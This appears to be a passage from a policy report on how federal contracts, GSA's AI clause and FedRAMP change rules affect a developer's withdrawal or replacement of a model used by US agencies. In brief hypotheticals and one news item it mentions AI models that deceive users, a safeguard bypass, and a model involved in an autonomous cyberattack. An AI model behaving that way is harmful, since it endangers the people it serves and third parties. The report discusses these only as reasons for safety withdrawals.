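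| Access to old and new models together | Reasonable effort to provide 30 days for major versions, 15 for minor ones | Reasonable efforts, with the same periods | Best efforts to supply the successor when an outside provider retires a model |
| Government's licence | Irrevocable during the contract, for any lawful government purpose | Narrower than in March | A licence to use the model, which the contractor generally still owns |
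| Refusals based on company policy | Banned | Ban dropped | No ban in FedScoop's or Legal 500's account |
| Suspension by the government | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | At any time |
| Decommissioning costs | Reasonable costs, without a cap, after termination for breach of the "unbiased AI" rules | Capped at a level the contracting officer sets | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

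The March draft would have restricted developers most. Under its paragraph (d)(2), an AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the discretionary policies of the contractor or the model's provider. A developer that stopped its model from helping with hacking after a serious misuse would have been applying such a policy.

The same paragraph did not require the developer to retrain the model or alter its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so a refusal that came from training could have stayed. For government customers, the developer would probably have had to remove any separate filter that checks requests before they reach the model. Developers can add a filter much faster than they can retrain a model, so the draft would have taken away their quickest alternative to removing the model entirely.

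GSA's aim was understandable, since an agency acting lawfully may not want a supplier's opinions to determine which analyses its staff can run. The Pentagon had made the same complaint about Anthropic. But the draft did not distinguish between a company's political or ethical objection and a measure to contain a newly discovered danger.

The March licence also included the right to "operate and access" the system through agreed methods, and the contractor could not revoke it during the contract. A developer that removed the model would therefore have withdrawn access it had promised to keep open. According to Pullin and colleagues, the June draft narrowed the licence and dropped the ban on policy-based refusals.

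### Which purchases the final clause covers

The final clause applies when GSA buys a system in which a language model is a "material feature" and government data goes into or comes out of the model. The law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) lists chatbots, agents and AI-enabled document tools among the products covered. The clause drops out of the contract automatically if the model is incidental to the product or the contractor uses the model only in its own back office. An agency that lost a minor AI feature in its accounting software would therefore have no right to notice under the clause.

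The clause is part of GSA's purchasing rules, so it does not govern the prototype agreements that the Pentagon signed directly with developers. It matters most for the Schedule and the OneGov deals.

### How much notice a contractor must give

Legal 500 gives adding or replacing a model as an example of a material change, which requires 30 calendar days' advance written notice. This gives an agency time to test the new model on its own work, warn its staff and look for another supplier if the results are poor. It also fits how developers usually retire old models, which is to announce an end date well ahead.

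A shorter period applies when the model belongs to another company. If the provider announces that it will retire (deprecate) the model, the contractor must tell the agency within five business days of the provider's notice and make best efforts to give it access to the successor. The two drafts had envisaged a minimum period in which the agency could use both models, but Legal 500 mentions none. Without that overlap, the agency loses a chance to compare the models side by side in an ordinary retirement. In a safety-driven withdrawal, though, a long overlap would only keep the faulty model in use.

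Under the seven-day rule, a contractor must report a material change in a model's behavior that increases bias, weakens safeguards or behavioral constraints, or degrades performance or truthfulness. In the March draft, the seven days began when the contractor identified the change, so the contractor could act first and report afterwards. Tightening a model's safeguards could also trigger the rule. For example, if a developer blocked requests about malware, the model would become less useful to a government analyst who studies malware, and the contractor might have to report a loss of performance.

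The period that applies therefore depends on the kind of withdrawal. A new filter leaves the same model in place, so it would probably need only the seven-day report. A return to an older version replaces one model with another, so an agency could reasonably expect 30 days' notice, although the developer might argue that both versions were the same product. Full removal adds and replaces nothing, but it would be odd to require a month's notice of a substitute and none of leaving the agency without a model. A board or court would probably treat removal as a material change too.

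Two 72-hour reporting deadlines could also apply. If an incident affecting the model may have compromised government data, the contractor must report it within 72 hours of discovery, send daily updates until it resolves the incident, and preserve evidence for 90 days. A developer responding to an attack could therefore switch off the model but not delete records of the attack. The contractor must also report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours of learning of it, so a developer that sold directly to an agency and removed a model without the required notice might have to report its own violation.

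According to MeriTalk, contractors must also disclose whether a model has been modified at a foreign government's request or to comply with its requirements. A developer that restricted a model worldwide to satisfy the European Commission would probably have to tell its American customers why.

### Emergency changes

An urgent safety withdrawal is hard to reconcile with a 30-day wait, so whether the clause allows one depends on its rules for emergency changes. Legal 500 confirms that the clause has separate rules for such changes but does not give their terms.

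The details of a rule for emergency changes could make a large difference. If a contractor may act at once and report afterwards, the clause does not obstruct an urgent withdrawal. If the rule only shortens the notice period, the developer would have to keep a dangerous model running until that period ended. It also matters who decides that an emergency exists. A developer would want its own reasonable judgement to be enough, especially when it could not share all its evidence immediately, whereas an agency might accept only a confirmed security incident. A rule about emergency *changes* might also let a developer substitute a safer model but not leave the agency without one.

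The March draft had no emergency exception, but its wording left developers some room to act quickly. The 30-day notice for changes to disclosed AI systems covered only a "planned" change, so a developer that acted the day after discovering a fault could argue that the change was unplanned. The draft also required only reasonable effort to provide both the old and new models for a time, and few people would call it reasonable to run a model for 30 days after learning that it was dangerous. Legal 500 describes the final notice duty without the word "planned", so developers may now depend much more on the emergency rule.

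A developer that had to withdraw a model quickly could still write to the contracting officer the same day. If the emergency rule covered the withdrawal, the letter would probably satisfy any duty to report. Otherwise, the officer could agree to waive the notice period.

### A developer's right to suspend service

Like GSA's general commercial terms, the final clause overrides a supplier's conflicting terms of service, including those a user accepts by clicking a button or visiting a website. Even if a developer's terms allowed it to suspend accounts immediately over a safety risk, an agency could insist on the 30 days unless the emergency rule also permitted immediate suspension.

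Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) pointed out that the March draft would have overridden terms the government had previously agreed to. GSA relaxed the clause's precedence over other contract clauses, but not over the supplier's terms. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), the final clause "supplements, and does not replace or modify" FAR 52.212-4 and GSAR 552.212-4, the general commercial terms that require a contractor to keep supplying. Giving 30 days' notice does not release the contractor from that duty, so the developer must both give notice and find a right to stop elsewhere in the contract.

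Applicable law and mandatory government contract clauses take precedence over the clause. If a US statute or regulation required a developer to switch off a model immediately, the developer could do so without waiting for the notice period to end. A promise in the company's own safety policy would not allow this, because the clause overrides conflicting company policies.

Here too, a developer would do best to negotiate a safety exception before signing. Paragraph (j) of the March draft expressly allowed an agency and a contractor to revise the paragraphs on the licence and on model changes when they agreed an order. Mondaq's *The GSA AI Clause Clock Is About To Start* (2026) urged contractors to do so. An order could, for example, let the developer disable a function immediately after a confirmed misuse, or remove the model if it supplies a named fallback within two days. The agency would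 then know what it might lose and could plan for it.

The June draft counted the clause as part of the schedule of supplies and services, the highest-ranking part of the contract. A safety exception would therefore not have outranked the clause just by being in that schedule, and it would have been wise to state that the exception applied despite the clause.

### When a reseller holds the contract

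A contractor must meet the clause's requirements even when another company controls the model. For example, if Carahsoft holds an agency's order for Claude and Anthropic removes the model overnight for safety reasons, Carahsoft may learn of the removal at the same time as the agency.

If the removal counts as a deprecation, Carahsoft can comply, because its five business days begin only when Anthropic gives notice. If it counts as an ordinary material change, Carahsoft should have given 30 days' notice of a removal it did not know about. Carahsoft's best efforts to provide a successor also depend on Anthropic having one to offer. A second reseller contract covering a different developer's models might help the agency more.

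GSA addresses this problem with a flowdown, a requirement that the contractor put the clause's duties into its agreements with its own suppliers. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) describes a June draft that would have extended the duties to the whole supply chain, including developers, operators, integrators and service providers that might have no contract with the government. Under the final clause, the duties depend on whether a supplier handles government data. A developer that hosts its model and receives an agency's prompts would be covered, but one that only published a model for others to run generally would not.

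Carahsoft would therefore need Anthropic to promise to pass on the information the clause requires. Legal 500 advises contractors to update their supplier agreements for this purpose. But a reseller has little power to impose terms on a developer whose product its customers want, and no developer would readily promise 30 days' warning of an emergency. If the developer refuses, the reseller must either risk a breach or stop offering the model.

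### Suspension and costs

The government can suspend its use of a model "at any time". In both drafts, suspension lasted until the supplier satisfactorily addressed performance issues, which implied that there had to be a performance problem first. The final wording has no such condition. The government may also run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors, so an agency could discover a fault before the developer did.

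The suspension right could help a developer that needs to act fast. If an agency agreed to suspend use the same day, the decision to stop would be the agency's own, and the developer could agree on a replacement before removing the model. But a developer with orders from dozens of agencies would have to convince officials at each one, some of whom might prefer a risky model to no model.

If the government ends an order for cause, the contractor may have to pay the cost of taking the system out of service. In the March draft, this liability applied only to breaches of the "unbiased AI" principles, which required truthful answers and political neutrality, so a safety withdrawal would not have triggered it. According to FedScoop, the final version applies more broadly to for-cause terminations and caps the liability at 25% of the affected task or delivery order.

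The cap would be $47,750 on an order for 1,000 users at GSA's earlier ChatGPT price of $191 each, and 25 cents on a $1 OneGov order. It appears to cover only decommissioning, so the agency could presumably still claim repurchase costs.

An agency would also need to recover its data. The clause requires contractors to support the export of government data in open or standard formats and to avoid restrictions that seriously hinder a move to another service. Customizations are less portable, because the government owns those built specifically for it but the contractor keeps the underlying model. If the developer withdrew that model, the agency might own a fine-tuned version it could not run.

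### Reactions

Contractors' main complaint was that GSA's terms for buying commercial products departed from commercial practice. In April, Coalition for Government Procurement's *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) warned that the burdens could drive firms out of the government market. In August, after the association had changed its name, Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) still objected to the departure from commercial practice in the revised draft. The association's members sell through GSA and would bear the costs, so they have an incentive to emphasise the burden. But resellers do have reason to worry about promising notice of decisions that other companies make.

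The Professional Services Council, which represents government contractors, took a more favorable view of the June draft (PSC, 2026). It welcomed the narrower licence but asked for a clearer scope and a phased start. It also called the flowdown duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Such a developer may not know that an agency is using its model, and it cannot withdraw copies that others have already downloaded.

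ACT's *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026) proposed a risk-based test for what counts as a material change. This would make it easier to repair small faults quickly, because the contractor would not have to give formal notice of every adjustment. But the contractor would usually make the first judgement about risk, and a change that looks trivial to a developer could break a task that an agency has built around the model's old behavior.

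GSA heard from academics as well as companies at a listening session on 14 July, according to Alston & Bird (2026). Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar, proposed a test there for information that exists because the government used an AI system and that could reveal how it works. The final clause has a similar definition, called "government usage context". Protecting such records makes sense because an agency's questions to a chatbot could expose an investigation. But it could also leave developers with less evidence of faults, which they find partly by studying how people use a model.

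Nvidia, a chip company that also publishes AI models, argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". GSA largely adopted that position in the final flowdown rule. Its clause still takes precedence over suppliers' terms, and Mondaq expects industry to keep objecting to that.

### Has the clause reached existing contracts?

Contracting officers may add the clause to contracts that predate 19 October, but under GSA's general rule in Koses's text, the contractor should receive "appropriate consideration", meaning something of value in return.

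GSA updates Schedule contracts by refreshing the standard solicitation, then offering the same changes to every existing contractor through a mass modification. According to Mondaq's May guide for Schedule holders, the clause was expected in Refresh 32. GSA later put it in Refresh 34, which it scheduled for 6 November 2026.

According to the guide, contractors have 60 days to accept a mass modification. GSA rarely grants exceptions, and it can decline to extend the contract of a company that has not accepted. If GSA issued the refresh on its November date and allowed the usual 60 days, contractors would have until 5 January 2027, so some Schedule contracts would still lack the clause in early December.

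Whether a contract includes the clause depends partly on when it began. OpenAI's 27-month OneGov deal began on 1 October, after GSA had released the final text but before its use became mandatory, so the deal would have included the clause from the start only if the contracting officer had chosen to add it early. Until a Schedule contractor accepts the modification adding the clause, its customers are covered by the older duty to keep supplying but have no right to the new clause's 30 days' notice when the model changes.

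## How do security authorizations affect removing and replacing a model?

When a developer withdraws a model, any replacement the agency uses with federal data needs security approval. Officials can usually stop using a model the same day, but starting to use a different one can take anywhere from an afternoon to a couple of years, depending mostly on whether the government has already approved the service that runs it.

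### Who approves a service

A cloud service normally needs two approvals before a civilian agency can use it. FedRAMP, which is part of GSA, certifies that the service meets federal security standards. A senior agency official, the authorizing official, then signs an authorization to operate, accepting the risk of running a particular system with the agency's data. Agencies can reuse the evidence behind a FedRAMP certification, but each makes its own decision. When OpenAI (2026) announced its certification in April, it described the new uses as "subject to each agency's policies and authorization decisions".

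The older route to certification, Rev5, is named after the fifth revision of the government's catalogue of security controls. An independent assessor examines the service, an agency sponsors it and signs the first authorization, and FedRAMP then reviews the result. According to FedTech's *FedRAMP 20x Is Live. Now What?* (2026), the paperwork could run to thousands of pages. The newer route, FedRAMP 20x, needs no sponsor. The company supplies measurements of its security performance, many of them automated, and FedRAMP certifies the service directly, according to *Navigating CMMC and FedRAMP Together* by the assessment firm Schellman.

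FedRAMP also renamed its levels in 2026. The old low, moderate and high levels roughly correspond to Classes B, C and D, and Class A is a new entry level.

FedRAMP's older authorization route was slow. It authorized 49 services in fiscal 2024, although it had reached 114 for fiscal 2025 by July of that year, according to FedScoop. FedScoop's *Grok-maker xAI gets USDA backing in pursuit of FedRAMP High authorization* reported that xAI, which sought a High authorization for Grok in April 2026, had to meet more than 400 security controls, and that Schellman estimated the process could take a couple of years. The newer route, FedRAMP 20x, ran its pilot for moderate services from November 2025 to March 2026. OpenAI announced its moderate authorization on 27 April, 13 months after GSA launched 20x.

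The Defense Department adds its own approvals. Its impact levels are 2 for public information, 4 and 5 for controlled unclassified information, and 6 for secret data. Top secret networks are outside this scale. The Defense Information Systems Agency reviews a cloud service and grants a provisional authorization, and an authorizing official in the part of the department that wants to use the service authorizes the particular system. Anthropic became the first AI company to get through the Pentagon's classified approvals in late 2024, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* That was more than a year and a half after it first released Claude.

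### Which products have approval

Security authorizations apply to the service that runs a model. In its *Public Sector FAQs* (2026), Anthropic says models are "software components, not cloud services" and so have no FedRAMP status of their own. An agency can therefore lose access to a model while the service keeps its certification.

The table combines Anthropic's support pages from March and April 2026 with FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam*, which reported where things stood in early November. The xAI entry dates from April.

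| Product | Company whose service has the approval | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise and OpenAI's API | OpenAI | FedRAMP 20x pilot, Class C (moderate) |
| Claude for Government | Palantir | FedRAMP High |
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | FedRAMP High and impact levels 4 and 5 in AWS GovCloud; impact level 6 in the AWS Secret region |
| Claude on Google's Vertex AI | Google | FedRAMP High, with Google's Assured Workloads controls |
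| Gemini for Government | Google | FedRAMP 20x pilot, Class B (low) |
| Grok Enterprise for Government | xAI | Seeking FedRAMP High, with the Department of Agriculture as sponsor |

Google's other government services have separate approvals, including those for its Distributed Cloud at secret and top secret level.

All the approved routes to Claude in the table run through another company's service. Claude for Government is Anthropic's own application, but it operates under an authorization that belongs to Palantir's federal cloud service, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude for Government* (2026). Palantir's FedStart programme lets other companies run their products inside its approved environment. Business Wire's *Anthropic Joins Palantir's FedStart Program to Deploy Claude Application* described an application hosted on Google Cloud that could also use models through Amazon.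 If Anthropic withdrew a model from Claude for Government, Palantir would presumably have to send the notices FedRAMP requires. Some Anthropic products have entered the 20x process, which could give the company its own certification.

OpenAI has its own FedRAMP certification, but agencies get a separate version of ChatGPT with fewer features. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* says this version supports only the basic chat mode. OpenAI could therefore need to remove a model from both versions. The FedRAMP marketplace entry linked from OpenAI's announcement listed one agency authorization for the service in a copy from 22 November 2026. That probably understates its use, because FedRAMP says it lacks the data to show how widely agencies use the pilot products.

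### What FedRAMP requires when a service changes

Until 2026, a provider needed permission for most important changes. According to FedRAMP's *Significant Changes*, now kept only for reference, the provider met the agency's authorizing official and wrote a request. An assessor planned the tests, and the official approved the plan before the provider could make the change. The assessor then tested the result, and the official could order the provider to fix it or return to the previous version. Routine changes were exempt. Ignyte, which sells compliance software, explained that some routine changes are so urgent that the full process would itself be a security hole.

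The new rules replace permission with notice for most changes. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sets out four types:

| Type of change | Example | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Replacing a faulty component with a better version of the same thing | No formal notice |
| Adaptive | Adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing federal data to new services | Give notice within 10 business days after finishing |
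| Transformative | Adding, removing or replacing a critical outside service that handles a significant portion of information | Give notice 30 business days before starting and again 10 business days before, then report afterwards |
| Change of certification class | Moving the whole service from Class C to Class D | Undergo a new assessment |

Thirty business days is about six weeks, longer than the 30 calendar days in GSA's AI clause. A company that sells through the Schedule could have to meet both deadlines for the same change.

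During "an emergency or incident", the rules let a provider make any significant change, including a transformative one, without the usual advance notice. The provider must still notify FedRAMP and every agency customer, supply the missing paperwork afterwards and complete any appropriate assessment. The paperwork includes the reason for the change and its effect on customers, so even in an emergency a provider could not withdraw a model without explanation.

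Whether a safety-driven withdrawal qualifies for the exception depends on the problem. FedRAMP (2026) uses the legal meaning of "incident", which includes a violation of acceptable use policies. If criminals broke the developer's rules by using a model to write malware, the provider would have a good claim to the exception. If the developer's researchers found in testing that the model deceived its users, there might be no incident yet. The provider could still call the discovery an emergency, a word that FedRAMP leaves to its ordinary meaning. That meaning would probably cover a fault serious enough to justify switching off a model overnight, but not a decision to retire it early as a precaution.

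Providers could adopt these rules from 4 July 2026 and must follow them from 1 January 2027, although Rev5 services have a grace period until 1 June 2027. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) set a goal of having most Rev5 providers on the notice system by the end of 2026. Some may still be asking for permission under the old process in early December. FedRAMP can also require advance approval from a provider under a corrective action plan.

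### Removal, a new version and a new developer

The rules have no category for withdrawing a model. FedRAMP defines a "significant change" as one likely to substantively affect a system's security or privacy, so a cloud platform that drops one of its many models might not be making one. But if a company's product sends every request to an outside developer's service, ending that connection removes a critical outside service, and the company would have to give six weeks' notice unless the emergency exception applied.

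A new version from the same developer would normally be an adaptive change, which the provider can make first and report later. Returning to a version the service has run before should also be an adaptive change. This is a considerable improvement for developers, because under the old process an agency official might have had to approve the return to a safer model in advance.

Whether moving to a different developer requires more notice depends on where federal data goes. Adding another company's model to Bedrock would probably be an adaptive change if Amazon ran the model on its own approved machines. A software firm that switched from sending agency documents to OpenAI to sending them to Google would be making a transformative change, because it would be replacing a critical outside service.

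FedRAMP also monitors services after certification, but this may not reveal the faults that lead to a model's withdrawal for safety reasons. Providers must send agencies a quarterly report of incidents, transformative changes and vulnerabilities they have decided not to fix fully, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). FedRAMP's definition of a reportable incident covers only harm, or likely harm, to the confidentiality or integrity of federal data. If a model told a user how to make a pathogen more dangerous, that would fall outside the definition, so agencies would have to learn of the problem from the developer or from their own tests.

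An agency that wants to stop using a service does not need FedRAMP's agreement. FedRAMP's draft rules (2026) require only that the agency send an email if the monitoring reports raise concerns serious enough that it might stop using the service.

### A chatbot loses its model

Suppose an agency's staff use a chatbot to find the rules on disability benefits, and the chatbot runs on a model in an approved cloud service. The model's developer discovers an easy way around its safeguards and asks the cloud provider to remove the model. The provider blocks it the same day, relies on the emergency exception and sends its notices later. The chatbot stops working, and the agency's authorizing official does not have to sign anything.

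If the same service offers another model that the agency's authorization already covers, engineers can switch the chatbot to it. The data stays on the same machines, with the same logins and records. Staff should still test the new model on a sample of old questions, because it may give wrong answers about a rule that the old one handled correctly. The authorizing official may want to see the results, but the agency does not need a new authorization. A small chatbot could be working again within about a day.

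Without such a model, the agency has to wait for one of these:

- The provider adds a new model and runs it on its own approved machines. This is an adaptive change, so the provider can introduce the model as soon as it is ready and give notice afterwards.
- The provider connects the service to another company's model. This is likely to be a transformative change. If the provider gave notice on 7 December, it could not start until about 21 January 2027, assuming that federal holidays do not count as business days.
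- The agency moves to a different service that FedRAMP has already certified. Its authorizing official must review the evidence and sign a new authorization, and the agency may have to place a new order.
- The agency chooses a service with no certification. It would have to wait for FedRAMP's assessment as well, which could take a couple of years for High.

Data sensitivity narrows these choices. ChatGPT Enterprise has a moderate certification, so an agency that used Claude for Government for high-impact data could not simply move that work to ChatGPT. The 20x route does not yet offer Class D, but FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x widely available to cloud services* reported that FedRAMP planned a pilot for the first half of fiscal 2027, which ends in March 2027.

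A provider might try to use the emergency exception for the replacement too. The exception covers significant changes made "during" an emergency, not only protective ones, so a provider could argue that the emergency continues while agencies lack a working service. This would postpone but not cancel the assessment, and the agency's official could still refuse to put data into the new service.

It makes sense to be stricter about replacing a model than about removing one, because a replacement can expose data to a system that nobody has checked. However, an agency with no approved alternative has a strong reason to ask the developer to leave the faulty model running for a few more weeks.

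### Faster approvals and what critics say

FedRAMP has been trying to shorten the wait for authorization. In August 2025, it gave priority in its 20x process to chatbots for federal workers. In June 2026, FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* announced that 20x was no longer a pilot and was open to cloud providers generally. In late October, Perplexity became the first company to receive a full Class C certification under the final rules. Nearly 100 products had entered the process by then.

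The notice system probably matters more to an agency waiting for a replacement, because a certified service can add models without starting certification over. OpenAI's April certification included GPT-5.5, and the company said it would use change notices to add features. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reported on 4 August that the newer GPT-5.6 models had become available through the same certified service.

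In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to aim to field new models within 30 days of their public release. Meeting that goal would give defense users more alternatives when a developer withdrew a model. It would also put new models into military use before their developers had learned much from public use, so the Pentagon might face more withdrawals.

Some critics doubt that FedRAMP's checks are reliable. Dudley (2026), in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, reported that FedRAMP had been an early target of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort. She also noted a conflict of interest, since the companies under assessment pay their own assessors. This conflict predates 20x, but it matters more if agencies do less checking of their own. In May, FedTech reported that most federal agencies had not yet reviewed a 20x package and that many were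 unsure what to do with one.

The pilot certifications are easier to criticize. The final rules for Classes B and C required more assurance than the pilot had, according to MeriTalk's *Perplexity Earns First Full FedRAMP 20x Class C Certification*, and FedRAMP had already certified 26 companies under the pilot. ChatGPT and Gemini for Government were both certified that way. The pilot was partly an experiment, and agencies used some of the products widely while FedRAMP was still working out the final requirements.

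FedRAMP also has a strong case for the change. It argues that requiring permission was one of the main reasons companies built separate government versions of their services. Waiting for permission could also delay improvements for agencies, including security improvements. Under 20x, providers are supposed to supply evidence continuously, whereas the old process relied on an annual assessment. A faster process also gives agencies more approved alternatives, which makes a withdrawal easier to accept.

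Neither process reveals much about whether a model is safe in the developers' sense. Kelley noted that the GPT-5.6 models reached agencies weeks after one of them had been involved in an autonomous digital attack. FedRAMP examines how well a service protects government data, and a service could pass that test while running a model that attacks other people's computers. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told FedScoop that a High authorization for Grok would undermine public trust in the government's use of AI because of the chatbot's record of biased answers.

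### Older models on isolated networks

A classified network has no ordinary connection to the internet, so someone has to bring in a copy of the model's weights and the software that runs it. The copy then works without contacting the developer. Each new version must go through the transfer and the network's security review again. FedRAMP's change rules do not govern these networks, so the official responsible for each one decides how long the review takes.

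A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models and to install new ones", but security reviews and reconnecting everything that used the old model cause delays. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told the magazine that even installing Microsoft Office "takes months and months and months". Users also have to learn a new model's mistakes, and Kahn worried that they would keep checking for the old model's errors and miss the new ones.

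Government users can have older models than commercial users, even on unclassified systems. When Anthropic announced Claude's approval for impact levels 4 and 5 on Bedrock, the available models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet v1 and Claude 3 Haiku. The "v1" suggests that Anthropic already had a newer model of the same name. The gap can be small when a government service is similar to the commercial one. Anthropic says that Claude for Government gets its latest commercial models, although some features take longer. Claude Code, its programming tool, was unavailable there in March and entered public beta in July, according to Anthropic's *Bringing Claude Code and Claude Cowork to government* (2026).

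This lag could occasionally protect a classified user, because a network still running last year's version might not have a fault that first appeared in last month's release. But if the older version had the fault, the classified network could keep running that version after every public customer had stopped using it. The developer might not know which version each network used, and it would not see the requests that could show whether anyone had triggered the fault.

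A developer's ability to get a model removed depends on who runs the network. In the AWS Secret region, Anthropic could ask Amazon to remove a model, and Amazon has staff with security clearances who can do it. On a disconnected machine, such as Google's air-gapped appliance, the developer relies on the customer to delete the copy.

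## How dependent are agencies on particular models, and what continuity plans must they keep?

An office that uses a chatbot to polish emails can manage without it for weeks while officials approve a replacement, but one that has built a model into its casework may have to go back to doing the work by hand. Federal rules require agencies to plan for computer failures and keep vital services running, but none of the main ones lists a developer's withdrawal of a model as an event to plan for. How well an agency would cope therefore depends mostly on how it set up its AI tools.

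### What the public figures show

Most civilian agencies must send OMB a yearly inventory of how they use AI. The 2025 inventories listed 3,611 use cases from 56 agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) reported the most, with 447, followed by NASA with 425 and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) with 367.

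These totals overstate how much agencies rely on AI because they include planned uses, pilots and retired tools. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reported that most of the uses had not moved past the pilot stage. NASA's total had been 18 the year before, and a spokeswoman attributed the jump to fuller reporting of research projects.

The inventory also understates the use of ordinary chatbots. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) let agencies certify that they used common commercial AI products without listing every instance, unless the use was "high-impact", meaning it could significantly affect people's rights or safety. Claude appeared in only 25 entries, although FedScoop reported that HHS gave it to all its staff in December 2025. One entry can cover a single laboratory's experiment or a tool used by thousands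 of employees.

Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said in April 2026 that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees. The Department of Energy also publishes estimated licence counts, which give a rough idea of how many of its staff would be affected if a product were withdrawn.

A product's name does not always show which model it uses. Microsoft's Copilot, for example, has relied mainly on OpenAI's models, and it appeared in 102 use cases, more than any other product.

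### Chat assistants, workflows and operations

The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not contribute to the inventory, but the Pentagon publishes figures for its GenAI.mil portal. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said in June 2026 that 1.5 million people were using it, compared with 80,000 AI users in December. Fortune (2026) reported that the figure was 1.7 million by the end of August, out of a workforce of about three million.

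These figures probably count everyone who has ever used the portal, so a person who tried it once in January counts the same as a daily user. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) described the portal in February as "used by 3 million civilian and military personnel", but 3 million is the size of the workforce, not the number of users.

For almost nine months, GenAI.mil offered only Gemini. On 31 August the department announced it was adding ChatGPT and Grok. If Google had withdrawn Gemini in the spring, more than a million people would have lost the portal's only model. By then five of the six military branches had made GenAI.mil their main AI platform, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil as their go-to*.

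Most people who use a general chatbot could cope with losing it. Someone who wants a memo shortened can usually ask another chatbot or do it themselves.

A withdrawal does more damage when staff use the model routinely. Before President Trump's order against Anthropic in February 2026, Department of Commerce staff used Claude to produce analytical reports, charts and documentation. The Energy Department's Idaho National Laboratory was testing it for coding. The Department of Homeland Security's Customs and Border Protection used Anthropic, among several suppliers, to summarise documents and generate text. If the model used for such a task is withdrawn, someone has to adapt the instructions to a new model and check the results before the work can resume.

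Defense staff have built many routines of this kind. CDAO (2026), the Pentagon's AI office, said that users had deployed hundreds of thousands of AI agents on its GenAI.mil portal in the first six months. In June the office also moved GAMECHANGER, an older tool, onto the portal, so GAMECHANGER's users now depend on the portal too.

Operational users on classified networks have had the fewest alternatives. In March, Tiron (2026) reported in *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* that until recently Anthropic had provided the only AI system able to run in the Pentagon's classified cloud. For months after the four defense agreements of 2025, analysts using Claude on classified networks, including through the Maven targeting system, had no other model to switch to.

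### Planning for a system that fails

Every federal information system needs a contingency plan under the catalogue of security controls maintained by NIST, the government's standards agency. The plan must identify the essential work the system supports, set targets for restoring the system, and explain how the agency will keep that work going in the meantime. The agency must also test the plan.

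NIST's controls deal largely with events such as power cuts, cyberattacks and damaged data centres, which is why much of their detail concerns backups and alternative sites. These help little when a developer withdraws a model it hosts, because the agency never had a copy of the weights to back up, and switching to a second data centre would not restore access to the model.

Another control requires agencies to replace components that the manufacturer no longer supports or find another source of support. This works for an old operating system, which keeps running after support ends, but a hosted model can stop working that same day. NIST also has a control for coordinating an agency's plan with those of its outside providers, but it is not in the standard set of controls for any level of system, even the most sensitive.

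An agency can still treat a model's withdrawal as one more kind of disruption. Its continuity plan would have to list the model as a system dependency, name a fallback, and include a rehearsal of the switch.

### Contract clauses for vital services

For some services, contracting officers add the FAR's *Continuity of Services* clause (1991), FAR 52.237-3. Under it, the contractor accepts that the service is vital and must continue without interruption. If the contracting officer asks in writing, the contractor must provide handover services for up to 90 days after the contract expires, and the government reimburses its reasonable costs and pays a fee. GSA did not change the wording when it adopted the rewritten FAR.

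The clause applies at the end of a contract, so it adds little when a developer removes a model partway through. It could matter more to a developer that planned to let an order expire, which is otherwise one of the simplest lawful ways to stop supplying a model. The developer might have to provide up to three more months of service at the contract's usual standard, though it could argue that a safer model would meet that standard during the handover.

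Many AI purchases probably lack the continuity-of-services clause. Under the rewritten Part 37 in *FAR Overhaul*, contracting officers include it when a service is vital and they expect difficulty in changing contractors, for example because the work requires special security clearances. Part 37 also defines a service contract as one that buys a contractor's time and effort, which describes a team of consultants better than a chatbot subscription. The FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* proposal (2026) would apply the clause to only one category of commercial purchase, apparently commercial services.

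The Pentagon has a stronger clause for crises in the DFARS, its supplement to the FAR. DFARS's *Solicitation provision and contract clause* requires contracting officers to include *Continuation of Essential Contractor Services* (2010) in every contract for services that support mission-essential functions. The contractor must keep a continuity plan and take part in drills. In a crisis, it must perform the listed services as the contracting officer directs, "notwithstanding any other clause of this contract". It must also put the clause into its subcontracts for essential services, so the clause could apply to a developer that subcontracts to an integrator such as Palantir.

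A contractor that expects to be unable to perform must tell the government quickly and help it maintain operations. A developer that switched off a model during a war would find it hard to rely on this clause, because it would be able to supply the model but unwilling to. It would be in a better position if the Pentagon had already approved a continuity plan that named a fallback model. The clause does not automatically apply to other transaction agreements, so the 2025 prototype deals may contain nothing like it.

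Civilian departments can have similar rules. DOLAR's *Service Contracts-General*, part of the Labor Department's purchasing rules, requires an emergency clause in every contract that supports the essential functions in the department's continuity plans. An AI model therefore comes under such a clause only if officials have listed the work it supports as essential.

### OMB's two memoranda

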